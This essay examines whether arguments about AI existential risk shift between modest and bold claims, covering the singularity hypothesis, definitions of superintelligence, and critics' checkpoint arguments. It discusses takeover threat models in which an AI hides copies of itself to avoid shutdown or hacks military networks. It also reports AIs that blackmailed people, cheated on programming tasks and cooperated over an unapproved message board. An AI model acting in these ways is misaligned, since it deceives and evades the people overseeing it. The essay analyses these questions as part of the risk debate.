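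If heavy use of AI in programming can double in five months without a noticeable speed-up, then writing code probably wasn't what held research back. That is evidence against line 2, or at least against the idea that line 2 follows quickly from the first half of line 1. The defenders' best answer is that the rest of line 1 hasn't happened yet, because people still choose the experiments and steer the work. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help, if research was getting harder, though in that case AI has so far only kept the pace steady.

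In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International explains the term as covering AI that *helps* scientists design, train and debug its successors. In the scenario, AI eventually does this without them. Anyone who quotes Kavukcuoglu as proof that the takeoff has begun is using the milder meaning to support the stronger one. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so it could be right even if AI had done little for Google.

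The test's verdict is still "bridged", because the AI Futures Project explains how it expects AI to get from one level to the next and publishes both its evidence and its mistakes. Thorstad's complaint is that the bridge is poorly supported. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, he called the people behind *AI 2027* serious and capable of well-grounded research. But he thought they had packaged the work as a story that would spread quickly, and that the arguments "really weren't there" when he looked closely.

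### Thorstad's charge of backpedalling

In the same interview, Thorstad made a different accusation that is much closer to Shackel's. It concerns the singularity hypothesis, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) had criticised for resting on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Some people are sympathetic to that criticism, because they too have lost confidence in the hypothesis and now worry about AI for other reasons. Others tell him that they never believed the hypothesis.

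According to Thorstad, these people defend a "weak singularity hypothesis". The two versions differ like this:

- strong: AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, typically a hyperbolic one, until it is orders of magnitude beyond humanity's
- weak: AI's intelligence will grow until it reaches AGI, but the growth needn't accelerate and the AI needn't end up vastly more intelligent than the leading humans

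He doesn't mind anyone defending the weak version, but considers it "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He objects to people denying that the hypothesis was about accelerating growth, which he says everybody agreed on until very recently. He also finds it telling that people who use the weak version don't cite anyone for the definition. He thinks they added "weak" to the old name to "backpedal".

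If he is right, the weak version is the motte and the strong version is the bailey. But he didn't name anyone who had made this move, so a listener couldn't check whether the people who deny the strong version had ever asserted it.

The missing citations are also weaker evidence than he suggests. They may show that the weak version isn't the traditional one, but someone who began working on AI in 2023 might never have believed any other version. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use "singularity" for the result of any rapid takeoff, even one without hyperbolic growth.

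Part of the strong version is also less settled than Thorstad makes it sound. He takes his definition from a 2012 anthology. As he describes it, the editors required some quantity, such as intelligence or economic output, to grow at an accelerating rate until there is a fundamental discontinuity in human history. People "typically" take the discontinuity to mean that AI would end up orders of magnitude beyond humanity, but somebody could have accepted the anthology's definition, including the accelerating growth, without believing that.

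### Who uses the weak version

The labels "weak" and "strong" predate this dispute. Four years before Thorstad published his criticism, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) openly distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. Neither definition quite matches Thorstad's, since his weak version stops at AGI and his strong version stops well short of infinity.

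*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, is the most prominent recent defence of a weak version of the singularity hypothesis. It answers recent sceptics, apparently including Thorstad. It defines the general hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. It then distinguishes weak and strong versions, and argues that the weak one is supported by much better arguments and is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety.

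Thorstad could fairly complain that their general definition leaves out the acceleration he criticised. But they don't deny that anyone held the strong version, and they spend about half the paper defending it with evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model. People who retreat to a motte don't usually keep defending the bailey.

They do need a reason to think the weak version is nearly as worrying, since an AI that stops around human level couldn't simply outthink everyone. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies would be one. Without such a reason, a reader could accept the weak version and still see no threat to humanity.

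The draft's defence of the strong version assumes that twice as much computing power gives twice as much research. When Kirk-Giannini posted the draft on a forum, a reader objected that human researchers bring different training and ideas, while copies of one AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that hires more and more people has to settle for worse ones, but every copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava would be as good as the first, and she could retrain and have new ideas. The reader agreed that the first few copies would help in proportion, but expected the benefit of further copies to shrink because a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots.

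This could decide whether there is an explosion. In the first row of the doubling table, each doubling of ability was supposed to double the amount of research. If each doubling multiplied *useful* research by only 1.4, the next would take 1.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.07 times as long, and progress would slow down.

The measurements are consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use a number, *r*, for how productive research is, and growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1. For software that solves one standard kind of optimisation problem, their source gives a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. The draft had misprinted the lower end as 0.082, and Kirk-Giannini thanked the reader for correcting it. In the terms of the doubling table, this range means each doubling needs between 1.3 and 2.3 times as much research as the last.

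Another defence concedes more. In the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the speaker accepts that "the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable", but maintains that recursive self-improvement could change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. This is an honest revision because the speaker states which claim the critics have weakened and which one remains, so readers know what a later argument can rely on.

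Thorstad's best example of people returning to the strong version comes from another argument. Some people tell him they can worry about extinction without the singularity hypothesis but need the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is very high now and will fall enormously if humanity survives this period. Longtermists need something like this because a permanently high risk makes the far future worth much less. If the risk were 20% in every century and humanity survived this century, it could expect to last only about four more. If the risk instead fell ten-thousandfold after this century, to 0.002% a century, humanity could expect to last about 50,000 more centuries.

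When Thorstad asks why the risk should fall so far, people tell him that AI will get so smart so fast that it will protect us from everything else. He replies that such an AI would have to come from a singularity. If the same person had just said that they didn't need the singularity hypothesis, they would be relying on the claim they had given up. Under the test, this would be shifting unless they had a separate reason to expect such an AI. But here too the people are anonymous, and someone might instead expect treaties or better institutions to reduce the risk.

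Thorstad describes a real fault that may well be common in conversation. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson don't commit it in print, and neither does the speaker who gave up the extreme scenarios.

### Starting from superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. MIRI's essay *The Problem* similarly argues that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

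Both theses are conditional. In the arguments based on forecasts of transformative AI, the speaker had evidence that the AI would arrive but little evidence about what it would do. A person who accepts the title of the book has the opposite problem. Someone who is 95% sure of it but thinks there is only a 10% chance of superintelligence this century would put the risk from it at

0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095,

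or just under 10%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could accept the title and not worry at all.

The missing number should be a forecast of superintelligence. Karnofsky gives a two-thirds chance by 2100 of AI that automates science, and using that number would raise the result to 0.95 × 2/3 ≈ 0.63. But such AI might fall well short of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the calculation would have a gap even if both numbers were right. It would also need an argument that AI that automates science would lead to superintelligence, like the AI Futures Project's.

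### A few years of human-level AI

Critics of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, many of whom share MIRI's worries, mostly disputed how fast superintelligence would arrive. *The Problem* claims that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards, a pattern so common as to "barely warrant mentioning". One critic replied that this was false of Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming.

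A defender of the essay checked some cases. Go programs played reasonably well by 2009 and took about eight years to surpass all human players. Computers could play chess at a human level in the mid-1960s but took roughly forty years to become far better than people. Recognising dogs in photographs took about five years. The defender conceded that the passage was hyperbole and suggested a milder version, in which people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years. The defender thought the essay's main point would still hold, because many people wrongly assume that skilled humans are close to the top of the scale.

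Another critic, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, thought the milder version made the argument much more complicated. If AIs about as good as people exist for several years before AIs that are wildly better, superintelligence will arrive in a world very different from ours, where everyone can see that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could study the weaker AIs for signs of hostile aims, have them do safety research, and perhaps use them to guard against stronger ones. The weaker AIs might be dangerous too, but people could probably keep them under control. The critic thought three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely.

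Someone who had helped edit the essay gave two answers. The first was that the extra years might not change the conclusion, and the editor was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also hold for a slow takeoff. The second was that a short introduction can't deal with every objection, and that this one mattered more to specialists than to the general public.

The critic wasn't satisfied and gave an analogy. Suppose you expect an invasion of the United States but don't know which coast it will hit, and you recommend a bigger army either way. It would still be wrong to tell people the invasion will come in the east, because they would be judging your argument on a false picture. The critic thought ordinary readers could easily understand the difference between superintelligence that appears suddenly and superintelligence that follows years of human-level AI.

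This seems right to the extent that the essay relies on speed. For example, it warns that developers will have to solve many problems on the first critical try, "with little time to iterate". That is true if takeoff is sudden, but much less obviously true if developers have three years to work with AIs that are almost as capable. So if the charge is about speed, this step of the argument has a gap.

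Another defender tried to close the gap by arguing that slow progress doesn't help. In this defender's analogy, you are raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn down your city. You learn everything you know about it while it is still too weak to do that. At some point you have to rely on those lessons with a dragon strong enough to kill you, whether it grows up in a day or a decade.

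The critic agreed that the two situations differ but did not accept that the lessons would therefore fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, anyone who claims that safety methods will probably stop working has to say which difference would break them. The defender answered with made-up numbers. If two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over, researchers might see early signs of twelve and foresee six more, which leaves six surprises.

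The number of surprises doesn't settle much on its own, though. If each of the six has a 20% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. If each has a 2% chance, it is about 11%. The critic and the defender disagreed about how likely each surprise was to be fatal, and neither had a way to measure it. Another participant thought there was about a 35% chance that AIs wouldn't scheme until after they had surpassed top experts and that people would by then have successfully handed the safety work over to them.

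The critic also complained, in terms that sound much like a motte-and-bailey charge, that MIRI's defenders "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. For instance, when the critic asked about the gradual case, one reply was that today's AI companies wouldn't use the extra time well. That is a reason to be pessimistic about the real world, but it doesn't answer a question about what slow progress would allow. Still, the defenders kept predicting catastrophe and changed only the reason, so they weren't retreating to a safer, more modest claim. One of them also said that the criticism made a rewrite of the disputed passage more likely.

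### Smarter than any person, or than everyone together

Even in an argument that mentions only superintelligence, the word's meaning can change partway through, because people use it for very different levels of capability. An AI somewhat better than the best human at everything isn't necessarily more capable than eight billion people with armies, laboratories and AI of their own. Bostrom's definition fits either level, since it compares the machine with "human performance" without specifying how many humans. Genewein and colleagues set their bar at tens of thousands of coordinated experts partly to avoid this problem. They also considered a higher bar, at which adding a large group of people to the system would make practically no difference to its performance.

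One forum writer proposed the name "Overwhelming Superintelligence" for an AI that greatly outthinks humanity as a whole. The writer had noticed people using "superintelligence" for AI that merely excelled at some coding tasks, and thought it hopeless to fight over the meaning of such a popular word. A clumsy name that nobody wants for anything else would, in the writer's view, keep its meaning more easily.

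The writer agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that if anyone builds Overwhelming Superintelligence without giving it almost exactly the right goals, everyone probably dies, but thought it was "totally possible" to build an AI that was merely smarter than any individual human without killing everyone. So even a sympathetic reader can think the book's title is true at one level of ability and false at the other. Müller and Cannon found a similar ambiguity in "intelligence", but the two levels here differ only in the amount of ability.

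This matters when somebody combines sources. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% estimate is for AI that beats top experts, while the claim in the book's title is most plausible for AI that nobody could resist. A speaker who calls both superintelligence and multiplies the probabilities needs to explain how the first AI becomes the second.

One possible explanation comes from the discussion of the new name. A participant thought it very likely that an AI somewhat smarter than people could build an overwhelming one within months or years if it was given the resources or stole them. With very limited resources, it might fail. At that stage, people could still prevent the worst outcome by controlling what the AI has access to. The participant therefore wanted separate words for an AI that is beyond control and an AI that could build one.

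The participant also objected that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. A fairly unintelligent AI might defeat a country that had connected its weapons to the internet and left them unguarded. Someone else therefore preferred "takeover-capable AI", and pointed out that individual humans have conquered large parts of the world while being only somewhat smarter than their rivals. On that view, the bold conclusion may not require the higher level, but anyone who draws it has to argue from what the AI can do and what people have left undefended.

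Another critic thinks many people in the AI safety community skip this work. The critic complains that they assume superintelligence will be able to "do anything", then corrects this to the fairer charge that they are far too vague about what it could do. The critic parodies them as answering every doubt about what a superintelligence could do with "After all, it's superintelligence", and concluding that governments must ban it.

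The parody describes a real mistake, which is to use "superintelligence" in two senses. An AI that can do anything could by definition invent a plague or talk its way out of a laboratory, but a forecast of AI that beats top experts doesn't predict an AI that can do anything. Anyone who relies on such a forecast still has to show that AI that beats top experts could do these things. The critic gave no example of a published argument that makes this mistake, and admitted that the assumption had become less common.

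Genewein and colleagues avoid the mistake. They expect that AI could pass human level by a wide margin, but they write that this wouldn't mean superintelligence could certainly cure ageing, rearrange matter with nanobots or build Dyson spheres, which are structures around a star that capture most of its energy. A story about the end of the world that depends on nanobots needs an argument that nanobots are possible and that the AI could build them before anyone stopped it.

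## How proponents answer, and when the critic makes the mistake

Proponents can answer the motte-and-bailey charge in two ways, whichever argument a critic has in mind. They can say that different people hold the modest claim and the bold one, or that even a small chance that the bold claim is true is reason enough to worry. Critics also make assumptions about AI's capabilities, so their arguments need the same scrutiny.

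### Different people, different claims

Suppose an economist says in an interview that AI will transform the economy, and the next day a researcher tells the same audience that AI will kill everyone. If a critic calls this a motte-and-bailey, the economist can fairly reply that they never mentioned extinction.

Shackel answered this defence in 2014 on the blog Practical Ethics, using his distinction between a doctrine and a fallacy. Separate remarks by two people don't make a single bad argument, but many people can hold the same doctrine. He wanted critics to be able to expose believers who advance the bailey "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

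His answer applies only to people who have declared that they hold the same doctrine, and the economist and the researcher haven't. If the researcher cites the economist's forecast as evidence that AI will kill everyone, the researcher has made a bad argument, but the economist has done nothing wrong.

The closest thing to a shared doctrine is probably a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published in 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Swoboda and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the signers included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as technology executives. All of them publicly endorsed a claim about extinction. If an interviewer challenges that claim and a signer defends only the forecast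 that AI will change the economy, Shackel's criticism is fair, even if the signer otherwise leaves talk of extinction to others.

But people could sign that sentence while disagreeing about how capable the AI would have to be, how likely extinction is and how it would happen. The main published arguments differ on all three. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume hostile AI, Karnofsky assumes hundreds of millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence. Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10%, while Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These are rival arguments for similar conclusions, not parts of one doctrine. A critic can fairly expect signers to defend the sentence, but not everything that other signers believe.

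Proponents pay a price for this defence, because rival arguments can't all count in full. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it happens, and a slow takeoff a 70% chance, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095.

If a critic then proves that a fast takeoff is impossible, this person has to expect a slow one, and the total falls to 5%. The critic hasn't shown that AI is safe, but a proponent who says that the slow takeoff was always the real worry has to stop quoting 9.5%.

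### When even a small chance would be enough

The small-probability reply concedes that the bold claim may well be false. "Perhaps no AI will ever be able to overpower us," a speaker might say, "but if there's even a 1% chance, we should worry." The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has defended the principle behind this reply in writing about the long-term future. Suppose you are 99% sure of a theory on which your decision affects one life, and give a 1% chance to a theory on which it affects a million. The expected number of lives is

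0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001,

and nearly all of it comes from the theory you think is false. So a critic who shows that a theory is probably false hasn't shown that little is at stake.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to how people use this principle. He thinks longtermists make several claims that are implausible to begin with and lack good evidence. One is that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. When he objects to these claims, some longtermists name a probability, such as 1%, and point out that it would be enough, rather than offering better evidence.

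Thorstad replies that anyone can do this for any claim. Someone could propose that people will one day spend their whole lives in ropes, listening to endless Christmas carols. That would be awful, but it isn't a reason to do anything now. The sensible response is to ask how likely that future is, rather than to invent a happier one to cancel it out. Thorstad says he would probably accept an estimate below 10^-100.

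He also argues that tiny probabilities are normal for ambitious claims about the far future, because there are countless such claims and most of them exclude one another. Such claims also tend to combine several others. For example, strong versions of the "time of perils" hypothesis say that existential risk is very high this century, will soon fall, will fall perhaps ten-thousandfold or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. If four independent claims each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000.

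His last complaint is about using the reply repeatedly. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kall all eight billion people now alive, that is 80,000 lives saved on average, at $12,500 each. If a critic points out that this estimate depends on a doubtful claim, and the proponent answers that a 1% chance of the claim being true is enough, the price rises to $1.25 million a life. Giving the same answer to another objection raises it to $125 million. Counting future generations could lower the price again, but that requires further claims about the future, which also need support.

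Yetter-Chappell replied under Thorstad's essay that he had already made an exception for cases where an equal and opposite possibility cancels the stakes, and that he didn't think the future of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils. He also said Thorstad had misread his 1% figure, which he had used to show how expected value works to readers who already found such a figure reasonable, not to persuade those who thought it negligible. He was objecting to an earlier paper in which Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" as if that settled the matter. Another participant thought the real dispute was whether the hypothesis deserved a very low probability, and was inclined to side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant less than about one in 10,000.

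I don't think either Yetter-Chappell or Thorstad has refuted the other. Yetter-Chappell is right about what follows from a 1% chance, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend that figure.

 The reply does better for AI than for most claims about the far future, since it doesn't need astronomical numbers. If there is a 1% chance of an AI that nobody could stop, and a 20% chance that such an AI would kill everyone, the expected toll among people alive today is

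0.01 × 0.2 × 8 billion = 16 million.

If the probability were 10^-15 instead of 1%, the expected number of deaths would be far less than one. The reply therefore depends on having good reasons to think 1% is roughly right. Those reasons have to come from arguments like the AI Futures Project's about automated research, and nobody has offered a comparable argument for the carols.

### A number, or a new motte

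A speaker can use a small probability as a bridging premise. For example, the speaker might estimate a 5% chance that an AI nobody could stop will arrive, explain that estimate, and add a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from this route is then 1%. Listeners who disagree can dispute the 5%. Carlsmith's table uses the same method with more steps.

The speaker in the invented debate could use the same number to retreat. The speaker says that AI will *probably* wipe out humanity and, when the listener objects, asks whether the listener can really rule out a 1% chance. The listener can't, and the speaker goes back to saying "probably". The 1% claim is now the motte, and it is very easy to defend because hardly anyone can rule out a 1% chance of anything this complicated.

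A critic can tell these cases apart by looking at what the speaker does with the number afterwards. Suppose that halting AI development would remove the risk completely, but would harm society as much as a 3% chance of catastrophe. A halt would be worthwhile if the risk were 10%, but not if it were 1%. A speaker who gets an audience to accept 1% and then calls for a halt is relying on a larger number that the audience never accepted. By Clarke's distinction, a 1% risk may motivate people to look into the problem, but it doesn't justify a halt.

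### Answering one book

A reader commenting on Shackel's 2014 post said that opponents of postmodernism use the trick as often as its defenders. Shackel doubted this but admitted that such things are hard to measure. Either way, a critic of AI risk can refute the bailey and then act as if the motte had been refuted too.

Barnett and colleagues ran this risk when they looked for a standard argument to answer and found none. They settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest to a canonical case. They describe its central claim as being that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They complain that the book supports this claim with parables instead of evidence.

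Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people or cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is human, and they think the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

They also reject the book's sharp line between the time when AI is too weak to kill us and the time when it could, after which every safety method has to work on the first try. They point out that nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it can't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can still find problems and fix them.

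A forum reader who found the overall case for doom fairly convincing thought the point about alien preferences was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous if they wanted things the rest of us don't. Another participant replied that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject, and that improving someone's argument can easily become making up a new one. The participant agreed, however, that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute the AI safety community as a whole.

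Barnett and colleagues seem entitled to answer the book as written, but a good answer to it doesn't necessarily answer other arguments for AI risk. It would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, for instance, because in their scenario AIs could do exactly what their owners asked and people would still lose control. Nor would it refute Carlsmith's six premises, which would have been much easier to answer than parables.

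Their conclusion leaves out most of these positions. They contrast specific risks that already have precedents, such as AIs that flatter their users, with the belief that AI "will inevitably kill all humans with very high probability". Someone who puts the risk at 10% holds neither view. Readers who took the essay as an answer to everyone who worries about AI would have to assume that the other arguments fail along with the book's, which the essay doesn't state.

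Another reader objected to the demand for empirical evidence, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. Barnett and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. That is a reasonable request to make of anyone who bases a claim about superintelligence on how present-day AI learns. The OpenAI agents' later cooperation over an unapproved message board is roughly the right kind of evidence, but people also break rules together, so the episode fits human drives at least as well as alien ones.

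### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the basis of the bold claim. They argue that intelligence isn't well defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think we should ask instead about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

The AI Futures Project answered them point by point, and on this one it borrowed from a not entirely serious 2017 paper. In it, Garfinkel and others used the usual objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They asked whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has a negative size if size means weight. These puzzles don't stop anyone from saying that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was definitely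 smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. But it works best when the gap in intelligence is very large, and many forecasts are about smaller gaps. Comparing top experts with an AI that narrowly beats them is more like comparing Einstein with Mozart than Mozart with the shrew, so anyone who uses such a forecast still has to say what the AI can do.

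Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could far surpass people at many tasks that matter. They think chess is an exception because human limitations matter so much there. In many other areas, they think, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

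The AI Futures Project accepts that there are ceilings but sees no reason to put them at the human level. That would be like learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can move faster. Forecasting has improved a lot since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it in the 1980s. He identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and websites later combined many people's forecasts in better ways. Someone writing in 1980 might have placed the ceiling on forecasting at the level of professional pundits.

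A reader who agreed with the group overall thought these examples didn't prove enough, because runners and geniuses often surpass their predecessors by smaller and smaller margins and never improve explosively. The reader suggested that, to show AI is different, the group should argue that it depends on things with far more room to grow, such as how many transistors fit inside a building. The group concedes in a footnote that people could already be at the limit for forecasting. AI's discoveries in mathematics are better evidence against a human ceiling, but chance doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, so they are weak evidence that AI can beat people at forecasting elections.

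### Does the risk depend on it?

The AI Futures Project says that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence is impossible, we would still face AIs as capable as Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli combined. It says these AIs would run many times faster than people and that companies could produce any number of them.

The group labels this as an "even if" and goes on defending superintelligence, so it isn't retreating to the motte, though it may look that way. It also adds speed and numbers, which could help explain how brilliant individuals become a dangerous population. But it does so in a single sentence, so a reader would need an argument like Karnofsky's to complete the explanation. The ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies doesn't support the "even if" claim either, because a superintelligence causes those deaths.

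Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for "power" makes it harder to dismiss the danger by attacking the word "superintelligence". Carlsmith had already defined his systems by their ability to do tasks that confer power, such as hacking and persuasion. Someone could agree that intelligence has no single scale and still ask whether AIs will be better than people at those tasks. The prediction about persuasion therefore bears far more directly on Carlsmith's argument than the complaint about the scale does.

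They count job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power among AI's risks, so they aren't claiming that AI short of superintelligence is harmless. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it needs separate study. They also write that they aren't claiming progress in AI will stop at the level they describe, and that they don't know what comes after. A reader who cites them to show that weaker AI poses no serious danger is adding a conclusion they didn't draw.

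### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a different case against the bold claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They granted, for the sake of argument, an AI that is better than people at almost any cognitive task, but argued that it would still depend on people to mine metals, build power plants and make computer chips. They thought it would presumably realise this and try to preserve us, since we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people could step in at each stage, or "checkpoint", on the long way there.

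Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they don't conclude that weaker AI is safe. They say that flawed, not very intelligent AI could kill millions, for example if a government gave it control of nuclear weapons, and that this is more likely than a similar disaster involving superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues drew on this essay and on similar remarks by others to reconstruct the argument:

1. A superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
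2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and shut it down if it becomes threatening.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

They find most of the checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence would exist by then. It might make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself so nobody could switch it off. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise a dangerous AI in advance and agree not to make it. They doubt companies would cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory joined.

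The test reveals a gap in the original essay that runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, because the AI becomes weaker partway through the argument. Richards and colleagues consider whether a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. They say the most obvious remedy is to tackle the manipulation that AI already makes possible, with education and software like those that protect people from phishing emails. This might well work against today's scammers, but the AI in their essay is supposed to be better than people at almost every cognitive task, and they give no reason to think the same training would work against it.

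Swoboda and colleagues' reply also has a gap. They infer from Bostrom's definition that a superintelligence could break into military networks and make itself nearly impossible to shut down, but the definition doesn't guarantee either ability. An AI could be far better than any human hacker and still have no way into a computer that isn't connected to anything. Swoboda and colleagues need evidence about actual defences, just as Richards and colleagues need evidence about actual persuasion.

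The point about dependence is also an argument only against extinction. A mine owner who needs miners has a reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them run the mine. An AI that needed human workers might likewise keep humanity alive but disempowered. Swoboda and colleagues don't raise this because they take "existential risk" to mean mainly the risk of extinction.

The checkpoints look less reassuring if we replace the superintelligence with the AI in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Companies would automate the economy because it was profitable, armies would automate weapons because their rivals did, and people would never see a machine frightening enough to make them stop. As line 3 says, people could intervene at every step, but they might not.

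A long list of checkpoints can also give false comfort. Suppose there are five, and people have a 50% chance of failing at each. If the failures are independent, the chance of failing at all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But the same commercial pressure could defeat every checkpoint. Say there is a 20% chance of pressure so strong that people fail at all five, and that otherwise they have a 37.5% chance of failing at each. The overall chance of failing at any one checkpoint is still 50% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375), but the chance of failing at all of them is now

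0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5 ≈ 0.21,

about seven times as high.

This weakens the essay's comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for not believing may be infinite. Richards and colleagues say that people who reasoned this way about AI would want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and they suspect that most AI researchers wouldn't accept that. The comparison is fair to anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but Carlsmith's estimate is more than 10%, and it doesn't depend on infinity. To use the comparison against him, Richards and colleagues would first have to show that the probability is tiny. The checkpoints don't show this, because they could all fail for the same reason.

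### Hearing superintelligence in every forecast

Critics can also object to a claim about superintelligence that nobody made. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish between disasters caused by accident or misuse and disasters in which AI pursues its own goals. Arguments about an AI's own goals typically assume AGI or superintelligence, but arguments about misuse often don't. They describe an experiment with an AI system that was built to design medicines and couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Researchers used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

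An official might cite a forecast of transformative AI when proposing stricter checks on who can order synthetic DNA. If a critic answers that superintelligence is science fiction, this doesn't address the proposal, which would make sense even if AI only helped a competent biologist work faster. The term "transformative AI" is vague, as Karnofsky admitted when he defended it, and the critic may suspect that the official means something more dramatic, but the vagueness isn't evidence of that. The critic could ask what the AI has to be able to do for the proposal to be worthwhile. If the official says "help a biologist" and later cites the same forecast to show that machines will seize control, the critic will have a real example of the motte-and-bailey shift.
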